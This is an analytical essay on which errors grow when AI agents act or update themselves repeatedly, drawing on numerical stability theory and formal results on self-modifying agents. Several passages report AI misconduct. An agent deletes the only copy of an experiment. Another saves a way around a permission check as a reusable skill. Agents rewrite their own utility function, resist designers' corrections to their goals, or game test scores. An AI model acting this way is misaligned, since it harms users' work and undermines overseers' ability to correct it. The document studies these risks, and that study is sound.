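# Which errors grow when an AI agent acts or updates itself repeatedly: an analysis with numerical stability theory

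## The question and the two kinds of repetition

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting. Each step starts from the results of earlier steps, including any mistakes. Many computer calculations have the same structure. A weather forecasting program, for example, rounds its numbers at every step and uses the rounded results in the next. Numerical stability theory, a part of the study of computing with approximations, describes when such small errors die away, when they settle at a bounded size and when they grow until the answer is worthless. The question is whether we can use this theory to distinguish the errors that fade from those that grow as an AI agent keeps acting or changing itself.

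Suppose an agent has to rename a folder of scanned letters by date. According to the instruction, the day comes first, but the agent reads it as month first. If the first letter is dated 17/05, the command fails because there is no seventeenth month, and the agent rereads the instruction after losing only one step. If all the letters date from the first twelve days of the month, nothing fails. The agent writes a script based on the wrong reading, runs it on the whole folder, builds an index from the new names and deletes the old ones. Each step is sensible given the one before, but the result is wrong throughout.

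*Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs by language-model agents, makes the same distinction. It counts an early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong data, as a failure if it makes all later steps incorrect, but excludes a faulty command that the agent itself corrects. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may come from hard stretches of a task, where several mistakes in a row would be likely anyway, so the gap may overstate how much one error causes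 the next.

### Where an agent can be wrong

An agent that books a trip to a wedding can make four kinds of error. Its values, meaning what it tries to bring about, are wrong if it looks for the cheapest fare when the traveller cares most about arriving before the ceremony. Its world model, meaning its predictions of what will follow each action, is wrong if it expects the ride from the airport to take twenty minutes and the ride takes an hour. It plans badly if it has the right aim and accurate predictions but compares only three of the forty possible routes and misses the only one that arrives in time. Finally, it can choose the wrong action, such as clicking on Saturday when it planned to travel on Friday.

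In all four cases the traveller misses the wedding, so the outcome alone is not enough to identify the kind of error. The step at which the trouble appears is not enough either. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort 6,967 agent mistakes into original mistakes and those that followed from an earlier one. Faulty actions made up 45.1% of the total, but only 35% of them were original. Of the mistakes in reasoning, 69% were original. The split is rough (two judging models agreed on it at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but it fits the example of the letters, in which the visible damage came several steps after the misreading.

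These parts also have exact definitions. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use ones close to the standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from everything it has done and seen so far. At each step the agent receives a utility u between 0 and 1, which expresses how well things are going by its own lights. The value of a situation is the total utility that the agent can expect from there on, with later steps counting for less:

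value = expected sum of u(now) + γ·u(one step later) + γ²·u(two steps later) + …

"Value" here is a number, while an agent's "values" are the aims that determine u. The factor γ, which is below 1, is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, utility ten steps away counts for about a third as much as utility now, and the infinite sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. With γ = 0.99, the upper bound is 100. Tětek and colleagues treat a wrong discount factor as a separate error, since an agent may care less about the future than the people it works for do.

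The horizon is the number of steps in a task. Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering runs averaged 28 steps and their computer-use runs 33, and the longest runs had 200. An agent's discount factor can give the later steps of a long task very little weight. With γ = 0.9, an outcome at step 50 counts for about half a percent as much as the same outcome now. The agent can therefore spoil step 50 with almost no effect on its discounted return, while its user suffers the full harm.

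### Steps and updates

The first kind of repetition occurs within one task, where the agent applies the same policy again and again as the situation changes. An error at one step affects later steps through what it changes in the world, such as a deleted file, a wrong entry in a table, or a false statement in the agent's own notes. The second kind occurs from one version of the agent to the next, and the policy itself changes. An error reaches the new version through whatever that version takes over from the old one, such as stored instructions, training data, or code.

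A self-update is any step in which an agent changes itself or helps to make the version that replaces it. Much of the literature calls this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, note that people define that term very differently, which has caused considerable confusion. The term also implies that the change is for the better. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what counts as a self-update with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested changes. If the agent reminds itself to run the tests before the current submission, it has not updated itself, because the reminder is lost when the task ends. If it writes the reminder into its instructions for future tasks, it has. Pu and colleagues add a further layer, in which the agent also revises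 the procedure that produces its updates, so an error in that procedure affects how every later version is made.

An error can be harmless in one kind of repetition and serious in the other. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and doesn't save it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it in later work. A model that trains on that work may learn to use it too.

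OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts a real case in which only style was at stake. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. One goblin in one answer does no harm, and the quirk did not grow within a conversation, but it spread across model versions. OpenAI traced it to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. Answers written by the models then went into the training data of later models. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

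Conversely, an error can cause permanent loss for a task and its owner without carrying over to the agent's next version. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, destroying the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader still counted the run as solved, so a developer who trains the next version on solved runs could pass on the habit without noticing.

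### A model in one line

One equation describes both repetitions in their simplest form:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + d

Here e(t) is the size of the error after t repetitions, on whatever scale suits the case. For a long task, t counts steps, and for self-updates it counts versions. Each repetition multiplies the existing error by the amplification factor a, then adds a fresh error d that doesn't depend on the existing error. Control engineers use the same equation for a machine under a steady disturbance, as in MIT's lecture *Matrix PID* (2025).

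Suppose that the error starts at zero and that each repetition adds 0.01. Everything then depends on a:

| Amplification factor | After 10 repetitions | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| a = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| a = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With a = 0.9, each repetition removes a tenth of the old error and adds 0.01. The error levels off at 0.1, where these two amounts are equal; in general, the limit is d/(1 − a). With a = 1, the old error carries over unchanged, so the total reaches 1 after 100 repetitions. With a = 1.1, the old error grows by a tenth each time, and the total passes 1,300 after 100 repetitions. After ten repetitions the three errors are still similar, which is one reason why short tests are of little use for predicting errors in long tasks.

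Making the agent more careful at each step lowers d. Halving d halves every number in the table, but with a = 1.1 the error still reaches any given large size only about seven repetitions later. Lowering a from above 1 to below 1 has a greater effect, because the error then stays bounded instead of growing without limit.

A bounded error can still be large. With a = 0.99, the error settles at 1, ten times higher than with a = 0.9. If an error of 1 means complete failure, the bound is not reassuring. An error can also stay bounded merely because the possible loss is limited. An agent with γ = 0.99 can lose at most 100 units of value, so its error is bounded even if it loses all 100. For a short task, a growing error can be tolerable. With a = 1.1, the error after five steps is 0.06, only slightly worse than the 0.04 with a = 0.9.

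The figures from Rahman and colleagues show that the share of wrong steps can level off while the harm from the first one remains, so the equation can mislead even when it fits. If the chance of a wrong step depended only on the previous step, the equation would describe that chance exactly in software engineering, with d = 0.030 and a = 0.374 (the difference between 40.4% and 3.0%), and the chance would settle at 4.8%. For computer use it would settle at 11.2%. Both values of a are well below 1, so wrong steps do not come to dominate the run. But a here multiplies the chance of a mistake, not the damage a mistake does. Most runs with a first mistake still failed, and in 84.1% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the last step looked correct on its own.

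A single number for e also hides how different kinds of error add to each other. The MIT lecture gives the general form, where e is a list of errors and a table of numbers replaces a. If an agent has equal errors in its world model and its planning, and each step multiplies each error by 0.9 and then adds 0.2 times the other error's previous value, both grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. Either error alone would shrink toward zero. A conclusion about whether one kind of error grows therefore holds only as long as the others do not feed back into it.

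### Who has asked the question

People who build or study AI systems commonly worry that errors might compound from version to version. Anthropic, whose models already write most of its code, warns in *When AI builds itself* that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intend) "could compound as the models build their successors". It also says that well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, and that this is what it is least certain about.

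Quintin Pope, in work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, draws an analogy between the two kinds of repetition. A language model learns from text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its small mistakes. Each mistake makes further ones more likely, and the output can decay into repetitive nonsense. Pope expects something similar when models choose their own training data over many rounds. If a model with a slight bias against some group were told to remove implausible texts, it would keep too many that are hostile to that group, and its successor would start out more biased.

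The blog post *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) comes closest to using the language of stability. It argues that deviations compound if nobody measures and corrects them, just as a rocket aimed at Mars and then left alone would miss by millions of kilometres, and that regular correction can damp them. The post concedes that the dynamics of self-improvement are still largely unknown, which means the value of *a* in the equation is also unknown.

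One open problem that Gong and colleagues list is to determine which safety properties come with "bounded degradation conditions" over a long and mixed series of updates, and under what assumptions. Tětek and colleagues come closest to an answer. They proved that when an agent can modify itself, small errors of choice can grow exponentially in the worst case, while errors in values, world model or discounting do not. Their proof assumes, among other things, that no one steps in to correct the agent. No complete theory appears to classify all four kinds of error under both kinds of repetition. Relevant results are spread across numerical analysis, control theory, reinforcement learning and writing on AI alignment, and many of them apply to agents only by analogy.

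## Conditioning and stability in numerical analysis

A calculation can go wrong because a slight inaccuracy in the data changes the answer a great deal, or because the procedure magnifies errors that another procedure would have kept small. Numerical analysts call a problem's sensitivity to its data its conditioning, and they call a procedure stable if it keeps its own errors from growing. This distinction matters to an agent's developers because they can replace a bad procedure but may be unable to change a sensitive task.

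### Hard problems and bad procedures

Suppose that a problem with data x has the exact answer y = f(x), and that a computer returns ŷ instead. The forward error is the distance between the two answers, as a share of the true one:

forward error = |ŷ − y| / |y|

The backward error is the smallest change to the data, as a share of x, that would make the computed answer exactly right:

backward error = the smallest |Δx| / |x| for which ŷ = f(x + Δx)

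Netlib's *Conditioning and FLOPS*, a set of teaching notes, uses the square root of 2 as an example. If a program returns 1.4 instead of the true value, 1.41421…, the forward error is 0.0142, or 1%. The exact square root of 1.96 is 1.4, and 1.96 differs from 2 by 0.04, so the backward error is 2%.

Here a change of 2% in the data goes with a change of 1% in the answer. The condition number is this ratio for very small changes. For a function of one number, with slope f′(x), it is

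cond(f, x) = |x·f′(x) / f(x)|

The condition number of the square root is always ½. For the natural logarithm it is 1/|log x| (Nicholas Higham, *What Is a Condition Number?*, 2020), which is very large near x = 1. At x = 1.001 it is about 1,000, so a 0.01% error in measuring x makes the logarithm wrong by about 10%, even if the computer calculates it exactly.

A rule of thumb connects the three quantities:

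forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) derives the rule that the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error. The computed answer is the exact answer for slightly different data, and the condition number limits how far that difference can move the answer. The rule neglects terms of the size of the backward error squared, so it is reliable only while errors are small. When the forward error is large, a tiny backward error means the problem is hard, and a small condition number means the procedure is bad. Higham adds that once the backward error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data, the answer is as good as anyone can expect.

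James Wilkinson, who developed backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s, had met the difference during the Second World War. Hammarling and Higham recount how Wilkinson solved twelve linear equations on a desk calculator, working to ten figures. Near the end a coefficient came out with four leading zeros, so Wilkinson expected at most six correct figures in the answers. Yet when he put them back into the equations, they fitted surprisingly well. With an ill-conditioned problem both can be true, since an answer may satisfy the equations almost perfectly and still lie far from the exact solution. (The remaining misfit is also the starting point for iterative refinement, a method of correcting the answer.)

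Stability is a property of a procedure over all its inputs. Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* calls a procedure backward stable if its backward error is always a small multiple of u, the largest relative error from rounding a single number. In ordinary double precision, u is about 10⁻¹⁶. A procedure is forward stable if its forward error is never much larger than the condition number times u. By the rule of thumb, every backward stable procedure is also forward stable. But some forward stable procedures are not backward stable, such as Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations.

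In the example of the scanned letters, the agent's folder was exactly right for an instruction with "day" and "month" swapped. The backward error was tiny when measured in words, but nearly every file name was wrong, so the task was very sensitive to that change. The agent was still at fault, because the instruction was clear about the order. If the instruction had been ambiguous, the result would have been as good as the user could expect. This is an analogy, since there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two instructions.

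Sometimes no change to the input would make the computed output exact, so no backward error exists. Multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers gives a table in which all rows are multiples of one another. Rounding the entries usually destroys that pattern, and then no other column and row would produce the rounded table. An agent's choices can also lack a backward error. If an agent pays a fee to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, no fixed ranking of the three makes all its choices right, so describing the fault as a small error in its values would be misleading.

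### One recurrence in two directions

A famous example shows how a bad procedure can ruin an easy problem. The Bessel functions J₀, J₁, J₂ and so on describe, among other things, the vibrations of a drum. At x = 1 their values follow the rule

w(n+1) = 2n·w(n) − w(n−1)

so it seems enough to look up the first two and compute the rest. Gautschi (1967), in *Computational Aspects of Three-Term Recurrence Relations*, did this on a computer, starting from values correct to ten figures. The last column below comes from NIST's *Linear Difference Equations*, a section of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions that the US standards institute maintains. It gives the factor by which the recurrence has multiplied an error in the second starting value, w(1).

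| n | True value of Jₙ(1) | Gautschi's computed value | Growth of an error in w(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.48×10⁻³ | 2.48×10⁻³ | 40 |
| 6 | 2.09×10⁻⁵ | 2.08×10⁻⁵ | 3,090 |
| 7 | 1.50×10⁻⁶ | −5.93×10⁻⁷ | 36,767 |
| 8 | 9.42×10⁻⁸ | −2.91×10⁻⁵ | 511,648 |
| 10 | 2.63×10⁻¹⁰ | −8.33×10⁻³ | 146,181,170 |

By n = 7 even the sign is wrong. At n = 100 the computer printed −2.6×10¹⁷⁵ for a number that is practically zero.

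Subtracting the true values from the computed ones explains the last column. The errors follow the same rule as the values, because the rule only multiplies by fixed numbers and subtracts. If w(0) is exact and w(1) is off by ε, the errors are 0, ε, 2ε, 7ε, 40ε, 313ε, .... A value correct to ten decimal places can be off by 5×10⁻¹¹. By n = 10, that error becomes about 0.007, nearly 30 million times the true value. Gautschi's error was slightly larger because the other starting value was also inexact and the computer rounded along the way. The step from n to n+1 multiplies the error by roughly 2n, so the amplification factor grows with n.

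Computing J₁₀(1) is a well-conditioned problem. Near x = 1 the function is almost proportional to x¹⁰, so its condition number with respect to x is about 10, and the large error comes from the procedure. But this conclusion depends on what counts as data, a question that Higham's page on stability also raises. If the two starting values are the data and the recurrence is part of the problem, the condition number with respect to w(1) is about 2×10¹⁷, and the same error appears to come from the problem itself. Similarly, developers who treat an agent's sequence of steps as fixed may conclude that a task is too sensitive to errors to be done reliably, when a different sequence would reach the same goal safely.

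The safe method here is to run the rule backwards, as w(n−1) = 2n·w(n) − w(n+1). J. C. P. Miller realised that even made-up starting values will work. For example, starting from w(11) = 0 and w(10) = 1, ten backward steps give w(0) = 2,915,473,799. Scaling all the values so that w(0) equals the known J₀(1) gives w(10) = 2.625×10⁻¹⁰, within 0.3% of the true value, and w(1) correct to nine figures. In practice, one starts at a larger n and repeats the calculation from still larger n until the results agree.

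Both directions use the same arithmetic, but the recurrence has two basic solutions. One is Jₙ(1), which shrinks rapidly as n increases. The other, Yₙ(1), belongs to the Bessel functions of the second kind and grows rapidly. Every solution is a mixture of the two:

w(n) = A·Jₙ(1) + B·Yₙ(1)

An error in a starting value, or any later rounding error, adds a small multiple of Y to the computed solution. When the recurrence is run upward, this error outgrows J. When it is run downward, Y shrinks and J grows, so the error becomes negligible. NIST uses the term "recessive" for the solution that becomes negligible compared with the others, and "dominant" for the one that grows.

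The forward recurrence works well if Y is the wanted solution. An error of 5×10⁻¹¹ in Y₁(1) still becomes 0.007 by n = 10, but Y₁₀(1) is about −122 million, so the result is right to ten figures. A growing error is therefore harmless if the quantity being computed grows at least as fast. For an agent, the comparable question is whether the harm from an early mistake grows faster than the value of the work it affects.

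Some solutions we want to compute lie between the extremes. The Weber function at x = 1 satisfies a similar recurrence with an extra term, and it decreases more slowly than J but does not grow like Y. Errors outgrow it whether the recurrence is run forward or backward. We can avoid this by fixing a condition at each end and solving for all the values in between at once. Someone computing a table can do this, as can an agent that plans before it acts, but an agent already halfway through a task can't.

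### Several errors at once

With several errors, the table of numbers that replaces the amplification factor is a matrix, A. Leaving fresh errors aside, the equation for the list of errors is

e(t+1) = A·e(t)

In the earlier example, with its factors of 0.9 and 0.2, equal errors in the world model and the planning grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. Errors of equal size and opposite sign partly cancel, so each step multiplies both by 0.7. These two combinations of errors are eigenvectors of the matrix, because it scales them without changing their direction, and the factors 1.1 and 0.7 are its eigenvalues.

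Almost any starting error has a component in the fastest-growing direction, so the largest eigenvalue determines long-run growth, but the error can shrink at first. If the agent starts with a world-model error of 1 and no planning error, their combined size (the square root of the sum of squares) falls to 0.92 after one step and exceeds 1 again only after four steps. The error would therefore seem to be fading in a test of two or three steps.

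The opposite can happen too. Suppose an agent has an error m in its notes and an error f in its files. Each step removes a tenth of both, but the agent also works from its notes and so adds their error to the files:

f(t+1) = 0.9·f(t) + m(t)

m(t+1) = 0.9·m(t)

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so both errors eventually shrink to zero. But if the files start clean and the notes have an error of 1, the error in the files after t steps is t·0.9^(t−1). A ten-step task would end with this error at its peak of 3.9, and the error does not drop below 1 until step 35. Lakoba, in *Non-diagonalizable matrices*, derives the general formula, t·c·λ^(t−1), where λ is the repeated eigenvalue and c is the strength of the link from the notes to the files. With λ = 1 the error grows in proportion to t, although an eigenvalue of 1 might suggest that it stays constant.

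The size of the hump depends on how the errors are weighted. If an error in the notes counts ten times as much as an equal error in the files, the combined error in this example never grows. The weighting does not change the eigenvalues. Anyone who claims that an agent's errors grow temporarily therefore needs to justify the weights, for example by the harm each error does.

Errors can grow much more in long chains. Lakoba extends the example to a hundred quantities, each passing its error on to the next. With every eigenvalue equal to ½ and links of strength 1, an error at one end of the chain appears at the other end magnified by more than 10²⁸ after nearly 200 steps. The eigenvalues are also extremely sensitive to small changes in the matrix. Changing a single entry from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶ moves the largest eigenvalue from 0.5 to about 1.19, so errors that would have shrunk to zero now grow without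 limit. Accordingly, Higham and Knight (1995) found in *Matrix powers in finite precision arithmetic* that the powers of a matrix can fail to shrink to zero on a computer even when they would in exact arithmetic.

Temporary growth in the powers of a matrix is connected to how sensitive its eigenvalues are to small changes in the matrix. The Kreiss constant measures how far such a change can push an eigenvalue beyond size 1, relative to the size of the change. *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for $J$-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026) relates this constant to the growth of matrix powers. The temporary peak is at least as large as the constant, so to rule out a large peak, one must know how the eigenvalues respond to small changes, not just their values.

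*Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (Ghosh, 2026) analyses gradient descent with momentum, a training method that changes a network's parameters by a running total of past corrections. For a single parameter, this gives a 2×2 matrix whose eigenvalues have size 0.949. Although this is below 1, one step can multiply a deviation by 5.1, and some deviations remain larger than they began for about 30 steps. In a small network with 241 parameters, training went through nine sudden jumps in error and then settled down. The largest eigenvalue stayed between 1.00 and 1.04, while a measure of how close the eigenvectors are to parallel was about ten times higher during the unstable phase. An older test, based on the curvature of the training error, gave earlier warning of the jumps than this measure did. Because the largest eigenvalue was never below 1,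 some of the instability may have been ordinary long-run growth.

### Bias and chance

When a = 1, old errors neither grow nor shrink, and the total error is the sum of the fresh errors. If every step adds the same bias b, the total after t steps is t·b. If the fresh errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel. Their variances (average squares) add, so the typical total is √t times the typical size of one error. Ten thousand errors of 0.01 add up to 100 if all have the same sign, but typically to about 1 if the signs are random.

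Random errors keep some of this advantage over a constant bias when the amplification factor a is below 1. With a = 0.9, the accumulated error from a constant bias settles at 10 times the error added at each step, while random errors accumulate to a typical size of 2.3 times. With a above 1, randomness hardly helps, because the earliest errors are multiplied most often and soon become much larger than all later ones.

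The Vancouver Stock Exchange started a new index at 1000.000 in 1982 and updated it after every transaction. According to Saarland University's *The Software Horror Picture Show*, the index had fallen to 520 after 22 months, when it should have stood at 1098.892. The cause, which Nievergelt (2000) analysed in *Mathematics Magazine*, was that the program truncated the index to three decimals instead of rounding it. Truncation at each update lowers the index by 0.0005 on average, so about 1.2 million updates would account for the gap of 579 points. Rounding to the nearest thousandth, with independent errors, would typically have left the index about 0.3 points off.

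Wilkinson proposed in 1961 that, in practice, the number of operations in an error bound can usually be replaced by its square root. Mary and Higham (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, proved a version of this for many calculations in linear algebra. If n rounding errors are independent, average zero and never exceed u, their combined effect stays below about 5√n·u with a probability above 99.999%. Without those assumptions, the guaranteed bound is n·u. Mary and Higham also found cases where the assumptions fail. If a computer adds the same number repeatedly, it makes the same rounding error for long stretches. If it adds small positive numbers to a very large total, it eventually rounds each of them away, and the total stops changing.

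One remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero. A single error can be larger than with ordinary rounding, but as Higham explains in *What Is Stochastic Rounding?* (2020), small terms no longer all get rounded away in a long sum. Connolly, Higham and Mary, in *Stochastic Rounding and its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, proved the square-root rule for stochastic rounding without assuming that the errors are independent. It can be worth accepting larger errors at each step to remove a bias.

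Bias can also appear in a method that is unbiased for most data. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) investigated why training GPT-2, a small language model, with 16-bit numbers could suddenly collapse after several thousand steps. The standard rounding rule they used favours neither direction on random data, but in one part of the network the rounding errors tended to have the same sign and pushed the parameters in nearly the same direction step after step. Training became stable when Qiu and Yao either computed the affected quantity more precisely or changed the algorithm slightly to remove the bias.

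An agent's error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict its errors after a thousand steps. Copies of one model share the same tendencies, so their errors are likely to be in the same direction, and having them check one another may not remove the bias. The goblins in OpenAI's models came from a bias of this kind in the reward.

### Rounding errors inside a language model

A language model passes its input through dozens of layers, so even a single answer involves a repeated calculation. The classical approach bounds the growth of an error by multiplying the layers' maximum amplification factors. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) develops a theory of this kind, in which a layer that adds its output to its input multiplies an existing error by at most 1 + ρ, where ρ measures the sensitivity of the added part. If ρ were 0.5 in each of 32 layers, the error could grow by a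 factor of at most about 430,000. This is only an upper limit, so it holds both for an error that vanishes in the second layer and for one that grows throughout.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by slightly changing the numbers that represent a prompt and comparing the model's final internal state before and after. The smallest changes either disappeared in rounding or grew rapidly in the early layers and kept growing through the network. The paper distinguishes three ranges of change. Below a threshold that depends on the input, the output stays the same. Somewhat above it, rounding errors dominate and the output jumps erratically. With larger changes, the output follows the real change in the input.

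They also measured the change in the output divided by the change in the input over many tiny steps. The median was zero, but the average reached 8.8 million for Llama on one set of questions. The average is this large because it divides small jumps by extremely small changes in the input. The largest total change in the internal state was only between about 0.0001 and 0.015. The output stays constant almost everywhere and jumps abruptly at a few points, so neither the median nor the average describes the effect of a typical small change in the input.

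The direction of a nudge also matters only when the nudge is large enough. Nudges of 0.1 grew much more in some directions than in others, as they would when multiplied by a matrix, but nudges of 10⁻¹⁰ grew about equally even in very different directions. Islam and colleagues recovered the ordinary behaviour by averaging. A single measurement in the most sensitive direction gave an amplification factor above 900, but the average over 100 slightly perturbed runs was about 600, close to the theoretical value of 615. The model as a mathematical function therefore has an amplification factor in each direction, but when a program computes it with rounded numbers, the factor depends on the size of the error. The equation e(t+1) = a·e(t) + d with a fixed a therefore does not apply to the program.

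Such jumps can change the text when two possible next words are nearly tied, but a jump of the same size makes no difference when one word has a clear lead. Islam and colleagues constructed a near-tie and mapped the model's choice on a very fine grid of nudges. Neighbouring points gave different words in about 16% of cases. Higher numerical precision moved the thresholds but did not remove them. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains a good part of the failures of multi-agent systems, but they experimented only on single models, so this remains a guess.

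The misread date in the letters example has a similar pattern, since it wastes the work on either one step or the whole folder. An average amplification factor over many such folders would describe neither outcome.

The average rate at which errors grow along one path can still be informative for a calculation that feeds its output back in. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gave one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a fixed prompt and repeatedly fed back a weighted average of the next words it considered likely. Depending on the settings, the loop either settled into repeating text or wandered chaotically. Jones then reran the same loops, changing only how the computer grouped them for processing, which alters the rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones, and the chaotic loops diverged from their original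 runs at about the pace expected from their average growth rate. These counts do not apply directly to ordinary text generation, where the model picks actual words and its context keeps growing. They do show that, within this one model, rounding differences mostly faded at some settings and grew at others.

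## A proved classification for self-modifying agents

Measurements on a single model can show whether its rounding errors fade or grow, but not what happens to a mistake in an agent's values. For agents that can change themselves, theorems separate the errors that can grow from those that can't. These theorems developed from an informal argument about goals.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions, the numerical measures of what they try to achieve. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If it accepted a change that made it want to burn them, it would then work against its present goal. An agent that foresees this and judges by its present goal refuses the change. Omohundro allows three exceptions: a utility function that refers to its own stored copy, one that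 takes up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting parts of it, and one to which the agent adds a preference for retaliation to deter attackers.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality alone leads an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it has, since the old goal is no longer its own. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that decision theory gives agents a bias toward keeping their desires, even if those desires are random. The dispute over timing does not arise in the formal models, because the agent chooses its successor while its old utility function still applies.

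### Actions that name the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. At each step t, the agent chooses a pair:

a(t) = (action in the world, name of the policy for step t+1)

The world responds with an observation, and the policy the agent just named chooses the next pair. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. The model uses names, such as the text of a program, because the agent cannot have every possible policy among its options. A policy is a rule for choosing among all the options, so if the options included every policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.

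At any step, the agent can switch to any policy that has a name. The switch itself does not affect the agent's observations or utility, which depend only on what the new policy then does.

Every step can produce a new version of the agent, so t counts both steps and versions. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here. A program that adjusts its estimates after every reward still follows one policy, because the adjusting is part of that policy.

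Whether the option to self-modify does harm depends on how the agent calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug also lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The command promises it the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), so no other policy looks better.
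- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. The command makes no difference to its calculation, so it may send it by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the policy it names will actually do. Its successor would no longer care about winning and would play badly, so the agent does not send the command.

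Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts selects actions as good as those the first would have selected. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and the agent could name a successor that would select a worse action after some possible observation. Every observation in the model has a positive probability, so naming that successor has a strictly lower expected value than naming the original policy. An agent following an optimal policy therefore doesn't name that successor, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

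Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown a weaker result: if the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so, one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy is safe in this sense, however it breaks ties. Their guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, and a later policy may be bad in all others. A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to change its utility function, even if they wrote the wrong one.

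The theorem requires an agent that always finds the best action and knows what each action is worth. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out that the theorem takes the evaluation of outcomes as given. They construct a series of updates that each raise a time-limited test score while the true score falls. For agents that learn from limited data, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proved in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that self-modification preserves general learning guarantees only if the set of models the agent can reach keeps a bounded capacity.

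### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but gave the agent one of four flaws. An *ε-optimizer* chooses a first action, including the policy it names, whose expected discounted value is at most ε below the best. The other three agents optimize perfectly but work from wrong information. A *misaligned* agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by at most ε in any situation. An *ignorant* agent (Everitt and colleagues use the word differently) gives any set of next observations a probability that is off by at most ε. An *impatient* agent uses a discount factor γ below the correct one (G in the table).

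The table gives the most each agent can lose from step t onward, compared with the best it could still do from there. Tětek and colleagues do not discount this loss for the steps that have already passed, so a loss at step 500 counts as much as the same loss at the start. In the examples, ε is 0.01 and the correct discount factor is 0.99, so no agent can lose more than 100.

| Agent | Bound on the loss from step t onward | Example |
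|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at the start, 100 from about step 917 |
| Misaligned | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 at every step |
| Ignorant | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 at every step |
| Impatient | about (2·G^(−1/lg γ) − 1)/(1−G) | 87 at every step, for γ = 0.9 |

Only the first bound, the ε-optimizer's, depends on t, and it starts out by far the smallest. It stays below the misaligned agent's bound for about the first 500 steps. The ignorant agent's bound guarantees almost nothing from the beginning.

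### Slightly worse choices

The proof for the ε-optimizer is short. Suppose that the agent's expected loss from step t onward is δ. Discounted back to the first step, this loss is γ^(t−1)·δ. Because the agent is an ε-optimizer at the start, it can lose at most ε in total when measured from there. So γ^(t−1)·δ ≤ ε, and therefore

δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1)

The loss also cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible gain. When ε = 0, the bound is zero at every step, which recovers the theorem of Everitt and colleagues except in situations with probability zero.

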